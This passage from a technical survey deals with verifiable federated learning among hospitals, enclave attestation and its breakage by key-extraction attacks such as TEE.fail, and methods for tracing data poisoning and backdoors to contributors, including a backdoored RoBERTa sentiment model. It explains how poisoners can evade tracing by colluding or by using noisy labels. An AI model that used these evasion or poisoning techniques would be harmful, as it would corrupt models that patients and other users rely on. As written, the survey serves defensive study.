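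This suits federated learning, where each hospital's exclave holds that hospital's own scans, but not the central pool, where the cloud operator could read everyone's scans. Even in federated learning, the server's operator could read each hospital's updates, so the hospitals would need to add noise or use secure aggregation. A central enclave could still use the record format and the graph, but would also have to keep its memory secret.

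Exclaves don't exist on current hardware. An AMD enclave has to hold a secret key to communicate with the coprocessor, and side channels could expose that key. The exclave design replaces the key with a page of memory that only the exclave and the coprocessor can use, which would require AMD to change its firmware.

Guo and colleagues emulated this on ordinary AMD machines with a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip. The virtual TPM runs in the most privileged part of the same virtual machine and signs the records with its own key. They acknowledge that the emulation is slightly less secure than the real design, and the difference matters once an attacker can read the machine's memory.

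### VerifiableFL's overhead and limits

With four participants and six small models, VerifiableFL trained 5% to 11% slower than unprotected federated learning, compared with 1% to 7% slower for confidential federated learning with one ordinary enclave per participant. Signing a record takes about 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data takes 0.7 seconds. Much of the extra time comes from sending the model between enclaves. The largest model had 124 million parameters, so these percentages may not hold for much larger models.

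Reading data from the verified disk was 62% slower than from an ordinary disk, but reading is a small part of total training time. A program that removed abusive text from each participant's dataset ran for 257 seconds and added 2% to the training time. With ten participants and 100 rounds, checking all the signatures and building the graph took 0.2 seconds, and the records filled 2 megabytes. With 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, these figures rose to 19 seconds and 162 megabytes.

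VerifiableFL detects deviations but does not prevent them, and a participant can refuse to produce records. Like ExclaveFL, it doesn't aim to detect poisoning that happened before training. But the graph can prove that the agreed defences, such as a filter or a robust aggregation rule, ran on the hospitals' scans and updates.

### Attesting properties of datasets and models

A similar record can support a specific claim, such as the share of a hospital's scans that show a tumour. Laminator, an earlier system, did this with Intel's SGX. It ran a task such as training a classifier entirely inside an enclave, hashed the inputs and outputs, and had the hardware sign the hashes. Others could then verify the claims in a model's published documentation. But Laminator couldn't use a GPU, and all the data had to fit in the enclave.

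Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extend the idea to large language models, using an enclave based on Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Their system can attest several kinds of operation:

| Operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Original dataset | Processed dataset |
| Calculating a distribution | Dataset | For example, the share of each label |
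| Training | Dataset, architecture, settings | Model |
| Fine-tuning or compressing | Model, settings, sometimes a dataset | New model |
| Evaluation | Model, test set | Test score |
| Answering a question | Model, question | Answer |

The requester sends a fresh challenge with each operation. The enclave loads the inputs, runs the operation and collects a separate attestation from the GPU. It then has Intel's hardware sign the operation's name, the challenge and the hashes of all inputs and outputs. A verifier needs only these hashes and a list of reference values from a trusted source, so the dataset and model can stay secret.

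For the ten hospitals, PAL*M could prove that the advertised accuracy was measured by running this exact model on the agreed test set. It could also prove that 5% of the tenth hospital's scans are labelled "tumour", but not that those labels are correct. By linking several attestations, the consortium could trace a dataset through preprocessing and fine-tuning to an individual answer from the model. The prototype covers training on one machine, so it suits a central enclave better than federated learning. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attested training across several machines to future work.

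Large datasets stay on a disk that the machine's operator controls. If the enclave hashed the dataset once and read it again later, the operator could change it in between. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as training reads it. Because training reads records in random order, it combines the hashes with a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on order. Each record is hashed together with its position in the dataset, which exposes an operator who returns the wrong record.

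Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead of common operations below 11%, although two of their results are slightly higher, at 11.2% and 11.4%. They count overhead as a share of the total running time:

- Fine-tuning three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters had an overhead of at most 2.3%.
- Training a small model from scratch had an overhead of 5.6% with the dataset on disk, and almost none with the dataset in memory.
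- Preprocessing and calculating distributions had overheads of 38% and 43% with the dataset on disk, which means that they took 60% and 74% longer than without PAL*M.

The multiset hash accounts for most of this overhead. It takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the operation, which matters little when training on each record takes much longer. One pass over the hospitals' 100,000 scans would add about four minutes, plus the time to hash the larger files.

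### Watching training from inside the contributor's machine

Some contributors' devices are too weak to run the whole training task in an enclave. Sentinel, presented in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, runs the training outside the enclave and puts only a recorder inside it. The recorder logs the order in which the program's functions run, and monitors the training data, settings, gradients and weights for changes that the training code wouldn't make. The server can then check these records.

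The researchers simulated 100 participants and attacked the training software while it ran. Some attacks diverted the program to a malicious training routine, and others overwrote its values. With Sentinel, the backdoors never worked. With Krum, they worked on at least 97.8% of triggered images, but the attacks were variants of one designed to defeat Krum. With FLTrust, they worked on 0.1% to 49.5%. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, Sentinel slowed training by 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%.

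Sentinel's perfect score applies only to interference with the training program. It would help a hospital if an attacker changed its scans in memory during training. Like VerifiableFL, it wouldn't detect data poisoned before training, and its designers don't claim that it can withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine.

### What a leaked signing key allows

Someone who has a valid attestation key can sign any record, including one for a task that never ran. If the tenth hospital gets such a key, it can invent an update, sign a training record with the approved code hash and the expected dataset hash, and list the invented update as the output. The signature is valid and all the arrows in the graph match, so the hospital can again tamper with its updates, which attestation was supposed to prevent.

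The consequences are worse with a central enclave. An operator with a leaked key can present an ordinary program as the attested enclave, and the hospitals will send it the keys that decrypt their scans. Older records also become doubtful, since a forger could have produced them after the leak. The hospitals can reduce this second problem by immediately publishing a hash of each round's records.

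Dataset commitments and scanner signatures remain valid because they don't depend on the enclave's key. Limits on how far one update can move the model also still work, as long as the server applying them is honest.

### TEE.fail: forging attestations with cheap equipment

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that such keys can be extracted with second-hand equipment costing less than \$1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about \$170,000. A device placed between a server's processor and its memory observes the encrypted data passing between them. The attack works because current server enclaves encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so an observer can recognise repeated values.

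It requires physical access to the machine and control of its software. A hospital that hosts its own training server has both, unlike a cloud customer, who has neither. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design is meant to protect against whoever runs the server's software, but assumes that whoever houses the hardware won't tamper with it. In federated learning with an enclave at each hospital, the hospital that the other nine are trying to check fills both roles.

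| Target | Where the secret was | What the attacker needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's provisioning key | An Intel enclave's memory | Physical access | Forged SGX and TDX reports |
| Nvidia's GPU attestation | The researchers did not extract a key | A forged Intel report | Another computer's GPU report passed as the attacker's own |
| Signing keys of software in an AMD enclave | The enclave's memory | Physical access | The attacker could sign as that software |
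| The seed of AMD's attestation key, on Milan processors | The security coprocessor | Control of the server's software | Forged reports for any firmware version |

The first three rows come from TEE.fail. The Intel machine was fully up to date, so a verifier had no reason to reject its reports. These attacks would defeat PAL*M, which excludes physical attacks and assumes that the GPU and the enclave belong together. The fourth row is a separate attack from 2026.

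### Would VerifiableFL's key survive?

The exclave design would withstand TEE.fail as Chuang and colleagues demonstrated it, because they didn't extract the key in AMD's coprocessor. The prototype probably wouldn't, because its signing key belongs to a virtual TPM, which is software inside the enclave, and they did extract keys of that kind. They didn't test VerifiableFL itself.

On AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, the coprocessor's key isn't safe either. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the secret seed behind the attestation key without physical access. Guo and colleagues tested VerifiableFL on two processor models, and one of them, the EPYC 7763v, is a Milan processor.

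AMD had designed the key to stay secure even if old firmware had flaws. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly, and older firmware receives a value from further along the chain. Since nobody can reverse a hash, someone who breaks old firmware shouldn't be able to calculate the key for a newer version. But Shen and Qin used a flaw in old firmware to extract the seed, from which they could calculate the key for every version.

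AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first part of the attack as a legacy problem that a 2021 firmware update fixed. According to Shen and Qin, AMD also replied that the second part needed no action because it depends on the first. The update gives the other nine hospitals little protection, because the tenth could reinstall the old firmware on its own server, extract the seed and then sign reports that list the latest version. The consortium would do better to refuse Milan processors, which it can do because AMD's certificates identify the processor family.

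The situation for newer AMD processors is less clear. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) disclosed that an attacker with physical access might be able to run their own code on the coprocessor. The bulletin covers every generation from Milan to the 9005 series. It doesn't mention stolen keys, but running code on the coprocessor was also the first step of the Milan attack.

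### What vendors have changed by late 2026

Intel and AMD still exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise their enclaves will withstand. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms this for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so they expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

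AMD has gone somewhat further, releasing firmware fixes for the coprocessor problem between November 2025 and April 2026, although it considers the attack out of scope. Its newest attestation reports list which security fixes were active when the enclave started and which are active now. They also show whether the machine checked its memory at start-up for a trick in which two addresses lead to the same data. The hospitals should require these fixes, but the start-up check doesn't stop a device like the one in TEE.fail, and someone who has stolen the attestation key can forge these fields.

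Some companies that depend on enclaves have started to verify where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines the usual attestation report with a second one signed by a cloud provider, which shows that the enclave is running in that provider's data centre. Another approach is to accept only specific processors in places known to be secure. AMD's reports can include a unique chip number, but some cloud providers use an alternative signing key that hides it, so the hospitals would need to ask for reports that include it.

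Putting the tenth hospital's own server on an approved list would achieve little, because the hospital could still open the case. The ten hospitals could instead run all their enclaves in a data centre that none of them controls. The tenth hospital would then have no physical access to the machines, and its scans would leave the building only in encrypted form. The cloud provider would still have physical access, so the hospitals would have to trust it not to tamper with the machines or collude with one of them.

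## Tracing a backdoor or defect to its contributor

Suppose a doctor at one of the ten hospitals notices that the finished model labels an obvious tumour "healthy". The scan has a small mark in one corner, and the model gives the right answer once the doctor covers the mark. The attested records show that the agreed code trained the model on the committed scans, but not which hospital's scans taught it to react to the mark.

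Traceback means identifying which contributor's data caused a bad output. It is easier in one respect than filtering the data before training, because investigators have an example of the misbehaviour and can search for the records that caused it.

### CalTrain: searching for similar training records

CalTrain, the enclave-based system by Gu and colleagues, prepares for such an investigation as soon as training ends. A second enclave passes every training record through the finished model and stores four things about it:

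- a fingerprint, which is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final answer;
- the record's label;
- the contributor that supplied it;
- a hash of the record.

For the doctor's scan, the investigation would run like this:

1. The hospital runs the scan through the model and gets the wrong label, "healthy", and a fingerprint $F_{\text{test}}$.
2. The database searches the training records labelled "healthy" for the fingerprints $F_i$ with the smallest distance $\|F_i-F_{\text{test}}\|$.
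3. Investigators ask the contributors of the closest records to hand over the originals.
4. They hash each original and compare the result with the stored hash, so a contributor can't substitute a clean scan.
5. They examine the originals for triggers and wrong labels.

Only a few suspicious scans leave their owners. The server's operator shouldn't be able to reconstruct the other scans from the fingerprints, because the model's first layers are encrypted whenever they're outside the enclave. This assumes no participant gives the operator a complete copy of the model.

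Gu and colleagues tested the search on a face-recognition model in which other researchers had planted a backdoor. The model identified any face with a certain stamp in the corner as the actor A.J. Buckley. The paper presents three queries, each with the nine closest training images:

- For a stamped picture of the director Ridley Scott, all nine were poisoned images.
- For a stamped picture of the actor Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine included poisoned images and three pictures of women that wrongly carried Buckley's name.
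- For a stamped picture of Buckley, all nine were genuine pictures of him, since the model's answer was correct.

Only 49.7% of the images in Buckley's class were correct, as described in the first section. Gu and colleagues attribute Tomlinson's misidentification to both the poison and the wrong labels, so a single bad output can have both a malicious cause and a careless one, possibly from different contributors.

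They chose the three queries as representative examples, so the results don't measure how often the search finds the record that caused an error. The search also returns the closest records after an ordinary mistake that no particular record caused. A similar fingerprint doesn't prove that a record caused the error, because two scans can resemble each other just because they came from the same type of scanner.

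### Removing data to see whether the error disappears

A more direct test of cause is to remove some of the training data and check whether the error persists. Retraining the model for every possible group of records would take far too long. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, therefore remove large groups and only approximate the retraining:

1. The program estimates how the model's last layer would change if the model had to forget each record. It then divides the records into two clusters with similar effects.
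2. It makes the model "unlearn" one cluster by training it to give every label the same probability on those records, while keeping its answers on all the others.
3. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, the program clears that cluster.
4. It divides the remaining records again, and stops when it can't clear any more.

The program measures the model's confidence in a bad output by computing the loss with the wrong label treated as correct. A low loss therefore means the model gives the wrong label a high probability. In one backdoor test, the average loss was 0.09 at first, 0.02 after unlearning a clean cluster and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 91%, 98% and 0.1% for the wrong label.

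Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, including a backdoor triggered by an ordinary pair of glasses. In every one, at least 98.4% of the records the method flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one GPU. The researchers also adapted four existing defences to the same task. Two did well on simple backdoors, but all four failed on harder attacks. For a backdoor in a malware detector, only 2.1% of the records flagged by spectral signatures, one of the four, were poisoned, compared with 99.2% for the new method.

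The team also tried to evade its own method by disguising the poison. The disguises weakened the attacks considerably, and in every listed result where the attack worked at all, at least 94% of the records the method blamed were poisoned.

The method needs all the training data to be available during the investigation. An enclave could supply the data, but under MPC every round would have to process the whole dataset again, because skipping the cleared records would reveal which ones had been cleared.

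Camel, presented in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022), is simpler and works under MPC. It unlearns one contributor's entire dataset at a time, so for the ten hospitals it would produce ten models, each missing one hospital's scans. If the wrong answer disappears only from the model without the tenth hospital's scans, the tenth hospital is responsible.

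### When several contributors share the poison

Suppose the ninth and tenth hospitals each plant 250 scans with the same mark. Removing either hospital's data leaves 250 marked scans, which may be enough to sustain the backdoor, in which case the test would miss both hospitals. Leave-one-out values also fail when two contributors hold the same data, because removing one contributor leaves the other's copy.

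Rose and colleagues prove an idealised version of this. Let $\Theta_c$ be the set of models with the lowest possible loss on clean data $\mu_c$, and $\Theta_p$ the set with the lowest possible loss on poisoned data $\mu_p$. If some model belongs to both sets, then for every clean share $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$\arg\min_{\theta} L\big(\theta;\ \alpha\mu_c+(1-\alpha)\mu_p\big)=\Theta_c\cap\Theta_p .$$

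The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so halving the amount of poison leaves the same set of best models, all of which contain the backdoor.

Approximate unlearning is harder to fool than full retraining, because it also trains the model to be unsure about the records it removes. Suppose clean data never contain the trigger, and the model gives triggered images the attacker's label with probability $p$. In a simplified analysis with $C$ possible labels, unlearning a share $\lambda$ of the poison changes this probability to

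$$p'=p+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{C}-p\right).$$

If there are ten labels, $p=1$, and four hostile contributors each hold a quarter of the poison, unlearning one of the four lowers the probability to 0.775. Unlearning an honest contributor leaves it at 1, so the four are still distinguishable from honest contributors.

An attacker can make this difference harder to see by giving many of the triggered images random labels. If $p$ is 0.2, the attacker's label can still be the most likely of the ten, but unlearning a quarter of the poison lowers that label's probability only to 0.175.

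### UTrace: comparing directions instead of removing data

UTrace, the system that Rose and colleagues built, compares how each training record pushed the model with the push that would make the bad output more likely. If $z$ is a training record and $\hat z$ is the bad output with its wrong label, the record's score is

$$I(z,\hat z)=\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\eta_t\,\frac{g_t(z)\cdot g_t(\hat z)}{\|g_t(z)\|\,\|g_t(\hat z)\|}.$$

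Here $\mathcal T$ is a set of checkpoints during training, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at checkpoint $t$. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction. The tenth hospital can't lower its records' scores by having an accomplice plant copies elsewhere, because at a given checkpoint the formula doesn't depend on how many copies the pool contains.

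The program then has to turn thousands of record scores into one responsibility score for each contributor. Suppose a contributor has 1,000 records, of which 10 are poisoned and score 0.9, while the other 990 score 0. The average is $9/1{,}000=0.009$, which hides the attack, as average value scores would. UTrace averages only the $k$ highest scores in the contributor's set $S_i$:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{top-}k(S_i)_j .$$

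With $k=10$, the contributor's score is 0.9. With $k=32$, which Rose and colleagues used for images, it would be $9/32\approx0.28$. In one test with four hostile contributors, raising $k$ from 32 to 64 cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to under 40%. Choosing $k$ is hard because investigators won't know in advance how many poisoned records they are looking for.

To save space, UTrace stores gradients for only the last layer or two and compresses each one with a random projection. In the main image tests, each compressed gradient was 64 numbers long. At that size, storing gradients for the hospitals' 100,000 scans at 50 checkpoints would take 320 million numbers, or about 1.3 gigabytes.

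### How often UTrace finds the culprits

For the main tests, the researchers divided 50,000 small photographs almost evenly among ten contributors. The program flagged any contributor whose score passed a threshold, set so that about 0.1% of honest contributors would pass it. The table shows the share of hostile contributors that UTrace and a Camel-style unlearning method each flagged.

| Attack | Unlearning, one hostile | UTrace, one hostile | Unlearning, four hostile | UTrace, four hostile |
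|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% |
| The same with noisy labels | 22% | 99.5% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Errors on one subgroup | 92% | 72% | 1.6% | 24% |
| Clean-label, one chosen image | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 79% | 35% | 9.4% | 0.2% |

Unlearning found every contributor behind the simple backdoor, but with one hostile contributor it also accused 2.5% of the honest ones. UTrace accused 0.02%.

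UTrace's rankings were often more reliable than its accusations, which require a score above a threshold. In the clean-label attack on one chosen image, the top-ranked contributor was always malicious, even when no score passed the threshold. Investigators can therefore use the ranking to decide whom to examine first. But ranking first doesn't prove malice, because some contributor ranks first after every error, including an honest one.

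The simple backdoor used 2,500 poisoned images, or 5% of the pool. A single hostile contributor would have had to poison about half of its data. The clean-label attacks poisoned 1% of the pool, still four times the tenth hospital's 0.25%, so the table may overstate how easily UTrace would find that hospital.

Rose and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a fairly old language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. When writing style triggered the backdoor, UTrace flagged 81% of the hostile contributors, compared with 4.7% for unlearning. All of their tests used classifiers, which choose one label from a list. With a model that writes text, investigators would first have to decide which words of a long answer were wrong, then use the loss on those words. The calculation should be feasible, because the gradient-based Shapley method described earlier makes similar comparisons for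 language models' pretraining data.

Under an MPC protocol that withstands a cheating server, UTrace took 1,372 hours, or about 57 days, to compute the stored gradients for the 50,000 photographs. Camel's preparation took twice as long. Each trace then took UTrace about three and a half minutes on a local network and six hours over a simulated long-distance connection, compared with 27 seconds and 73 minutes for Camel. In an enclave, the preparation would amount to little more than running the model on every scan once per checkpoint.

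### Honest contributors with unusual data

A hospital that mainly does routine check-ups sends scans that are nearly all healthy. Its data push the model towards the answer "healthy", so the hospital may look guilty whenever the model misses a tumour. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, address this problem with a system called FLForensics. (The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.)

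During federated training, the server keeps the model $w_t$ and each hospital's update $g_t^{(i)}$ from selected rounds. After someone reports an input $x$ with the wrong label $y$, it calculates

$$s_i=-\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot g_t^{(i)},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The score is positive if the hospital's updates made the wrong answer more likely. The server then repeats the calculation with a random input in place of $x$ and the same label $y$, which gives a second score $s_i'$. A hospital that pushes everything towards "healthy" scores high on both, while a hospital that planted a backdoor scores high only on the first.

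Suppose the tenth hospital has $s=8$ and $s'=1$, the check-up hospital has $s=8$ and $s'=9$, and the other eight have negative scores. The program groups hospitals with similar scores and keeps the groups whose average $s$ is positive. It then compares each remaining group's ratio of $s'$ to $s$ with the ratio for all the remaining groups combined, which is $(1+9)/(8+8)=0.625$. The program flags the tenth hospital because its ratio, 0.125, is below 0.625, and does not flag the check-up hospital because its ratio, 1.125, is above it.

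At least one group must be at or below the overall ratio, just as somebody in a class must be at or below the average height. Investigators who apply the rule will therefore blame someone whenever any group has a positive score, even if all the hospitals are honest. They must first establish that poisoning caused the error, and Jia and colleagues also adapt their method to do this.

The UTrace study reports accurate tracing on five datasets. It also found that Poison Forensics and the record-level method on which UTrace builds do less well when the training data are unbalanced, even in centralised training. This is a reason for caution about UTrace, because its tests divided the data almost evenly, and data from real hospitals differ much more.

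FLForensics requires the server to keep individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. An aggregating enclave could store them instead.

### False accusations

A false-accusation rate of 0.1% is low for one investigation, but false accusations add up over a thousand. Suppose the ten hospitals are all honest and trace 1,000 ordinary errors in a year. If each hospital has a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold each time, the program will make about ten false accusations. If one of the 1,000 errors came from poisoning, the hostile hospital would be listed alongside about ten false accusations.

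The hospitals should therefore trace only errors that look like poisoning, such as repeated failures on scans with the same mark. They could also require several bad outputs to be traced to the same hospital before blaming it, although this helps less if the hospital's unusual patients cause the tracing to wrongly implicate it every time.

The threshold is also hard to set. Rose and colleagues set theirs by training models on clean data and scoring ordinary errors. The hospitals have no data they know to be clean, and if they calibrated on their own data, hidden poison could distort the threshold.

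Poison Forensics can help distinguish poisoning from ordinary errors. After the method first splits the training data into two clusters, unlearning either cluster should disturb an ordinary error, but a backdoor should survive the unlearning of a cluster that contains no poison. Shan and colleagues tested this on 100 ordinary errors from each of five datasets and had no false positives. Zero out of 500 is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. The check also correctly found no poisoning when the error came from an input altered to fool a clean model.

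### Complaints meant to frame someone

UTrace assumes that users who report errors are honest, but a malicious user could report an error that never happened or flood the investigators with complaints. Rose and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic commitments like those in Arc, a system described in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024). Arc cryptographically links training, predictions and later audits, so an auditor can check that a complaint concerns a real prediction by the real model. The ten hospitals could check a complaint more simply by rerunning the reported scan on the agreed model in an enclave.

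However, someone could use a genuine complaint to frame a hospital. They could search for an input that the model really does get wrong and that also leads the tracing program to identify that hospital as the source. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that such a "false flag" could work against their system. They think the attacker would need access to the training data, which makes the attack harder, and they leave its study to future work. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision.

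The tenth hospital could frame a rival more reliably by breaking into the rival's computers and submitting poisoned data through the rival's account. Every tracing method would then correctly identify the rival as the source of the data.

### What a trace can reveal about patients

UTrace releases one score per contributor because scores for individual records could help with membership inference, but contributors' scores can leak information too. Each one is the average of the contributor's $k$ highest record scores. Suppose a curious hospital submits its old scan of the politician as a "bad output", with the label it would have had in the pool. If the pool contains the same scan, the two gradients match at every checkpoint and the record gets the highest possible score. With $k=1$, the hospital that supplied the scan would get that score too, revealing that the scan was in the pool and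 which hospital treated the politician. With $k=32$, the match would be only one of 32 scores in the average and much harder to notice.

CalTrain's search is riskier because a scan identical to the one queried has a fingerprint at distance zero, and the search returns its contributor's name. Gu and colleagues consider membership inference inapplicable to their system because participants can't see one another's records, but two hospitals may hold the same scan if a patient moved between them.

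The consortium could limit the damage by letting only an independent investigator see the results and by rejecting complaints about scans that the model classified correctly.

### Contributors who have deleted their data

Privacy law or the consortium's own rules may require a hospital to delete its scans after training. Poison Forensics can't work without those scans. CalTrain and UTrace can still identify a hospital from their stored fingerprints and gradients, but investigators can't examine the deleted scans. They might know that the tenth hospital's records caused the error but never find out whether those records had a trigger, a wrong label or nothing wrong with them.

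The stored fingerprints and gradients come from patients' scans and remain linked to individual records, so a regulator might treat them as personal data that the consortium must also delete. Before training, the hospitals should agree how long to keep an encrypted copy of this evidence and who can decrypt it.

### Causing an error and intending it

A responsibility score estimates how much a hospital's records contributed to a wrong answer. It doesn't explain why those records were in the pool. The cause could be sabotage, a break-in, a badly written export program or an honest misdiagnosis, and investigators need evidence from outside the model to tell which.

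Investigators could start by comparing the disclosed scans with the hospital's clinical archive. If the archive lists a tumour and the uploaded label is "healthy", someone or something changed the label between diagnosis and upload. A faulty export program would probably have damaged other labels too, so changes confined to 250 early tumours would be more suspicious. If the archive also lists "healthy", the radiologist may have been wrong. Identical marks on scans from different machines would suggest that someone added them digitally. Login records might then show whether that person was an employee or an intruder.

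The legal consequences depend on the country and on what the other hospitals can prove. In broad terms, they would have three kinds of claim:

| Claim | What they would generally have to prove | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the consortium agreement | The hospital broke a specific promise about its data or conduct | Usually not |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | No |
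| Fraud | It knew that the data were false, or didn't care | Yes, or recklessness |

A high score alone would be weak evidence for any of these, because correctly labelled scans, such as the check-up hospital's healthy ones, can also contribute to an error. Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for the data owner, so they strongly emphasise keeping false positives rare.

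The agreement is probably the most useful of the three because the hospitals can write it to fit the technology. It could set a maximum rate of labelling errors and require members to disclose suspicious scans within a fixed time. CalTrain depends on such cooperation, and its designers assume participants will agree to it. The agreement should also let an accused hospital see the evidence and have an independent expert repeat the trace. A negligent hospital might then have to correct its data and pay for retraining, while proven sabotage could lead to expulsion and a claim for damages.

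### Repairing the model

Each hospital has its own copy of the model, so all ten have to stop using it, at least for the affected kind of scan. The surest repair is to retrain without the bad records. If Poison Forensics performed as well on the hospitals' 250 poisoned scans as in its weakest test, it would find 242 of them and wrongly flag about four good scans. The pre-training check in the earlier example missed 25 poisoned scans and discarded 998 good ones.

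Removing only those records is reasonable if the hospital was careless, and the hospital could put the scans back after correcting the labels. It is risky if the hospital was hostile, because Shan and colleagues designed their system to find the poison behind one observed error, so a second backdoor with a different trigger would remain. In that case, the consortium would do better to exclude the hospital's whole contribution. If that hospital supplied most of the scans of a rare tumour, the other members would have to find replacements or warn doctors not to rely on the model for that disease.

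Unlearning is faster than retraining, but the approximate versions don't guarantee that the model has lost the backdoor. The hospitals could also train the existing model further on marked scans with correct labels. Corrective examples weakened a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but in a cancer detector it would need to disappear almost completely. For federated learning, Jia and colleagues cite FedRecover, which recovers a clean model more efficiently than starting again. The hospitals have little reason to accept an approximation if retraining on their scans takes six hours, but it might be the only practical option for a large language model that took months to train.

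The hospitals should test the repaired model on the scan that started the investigation and on other tumour scans with the same mark. If the model still labels them "healthy", another contributor may have planted the same trigger, and the investigators will have to trace the error again.
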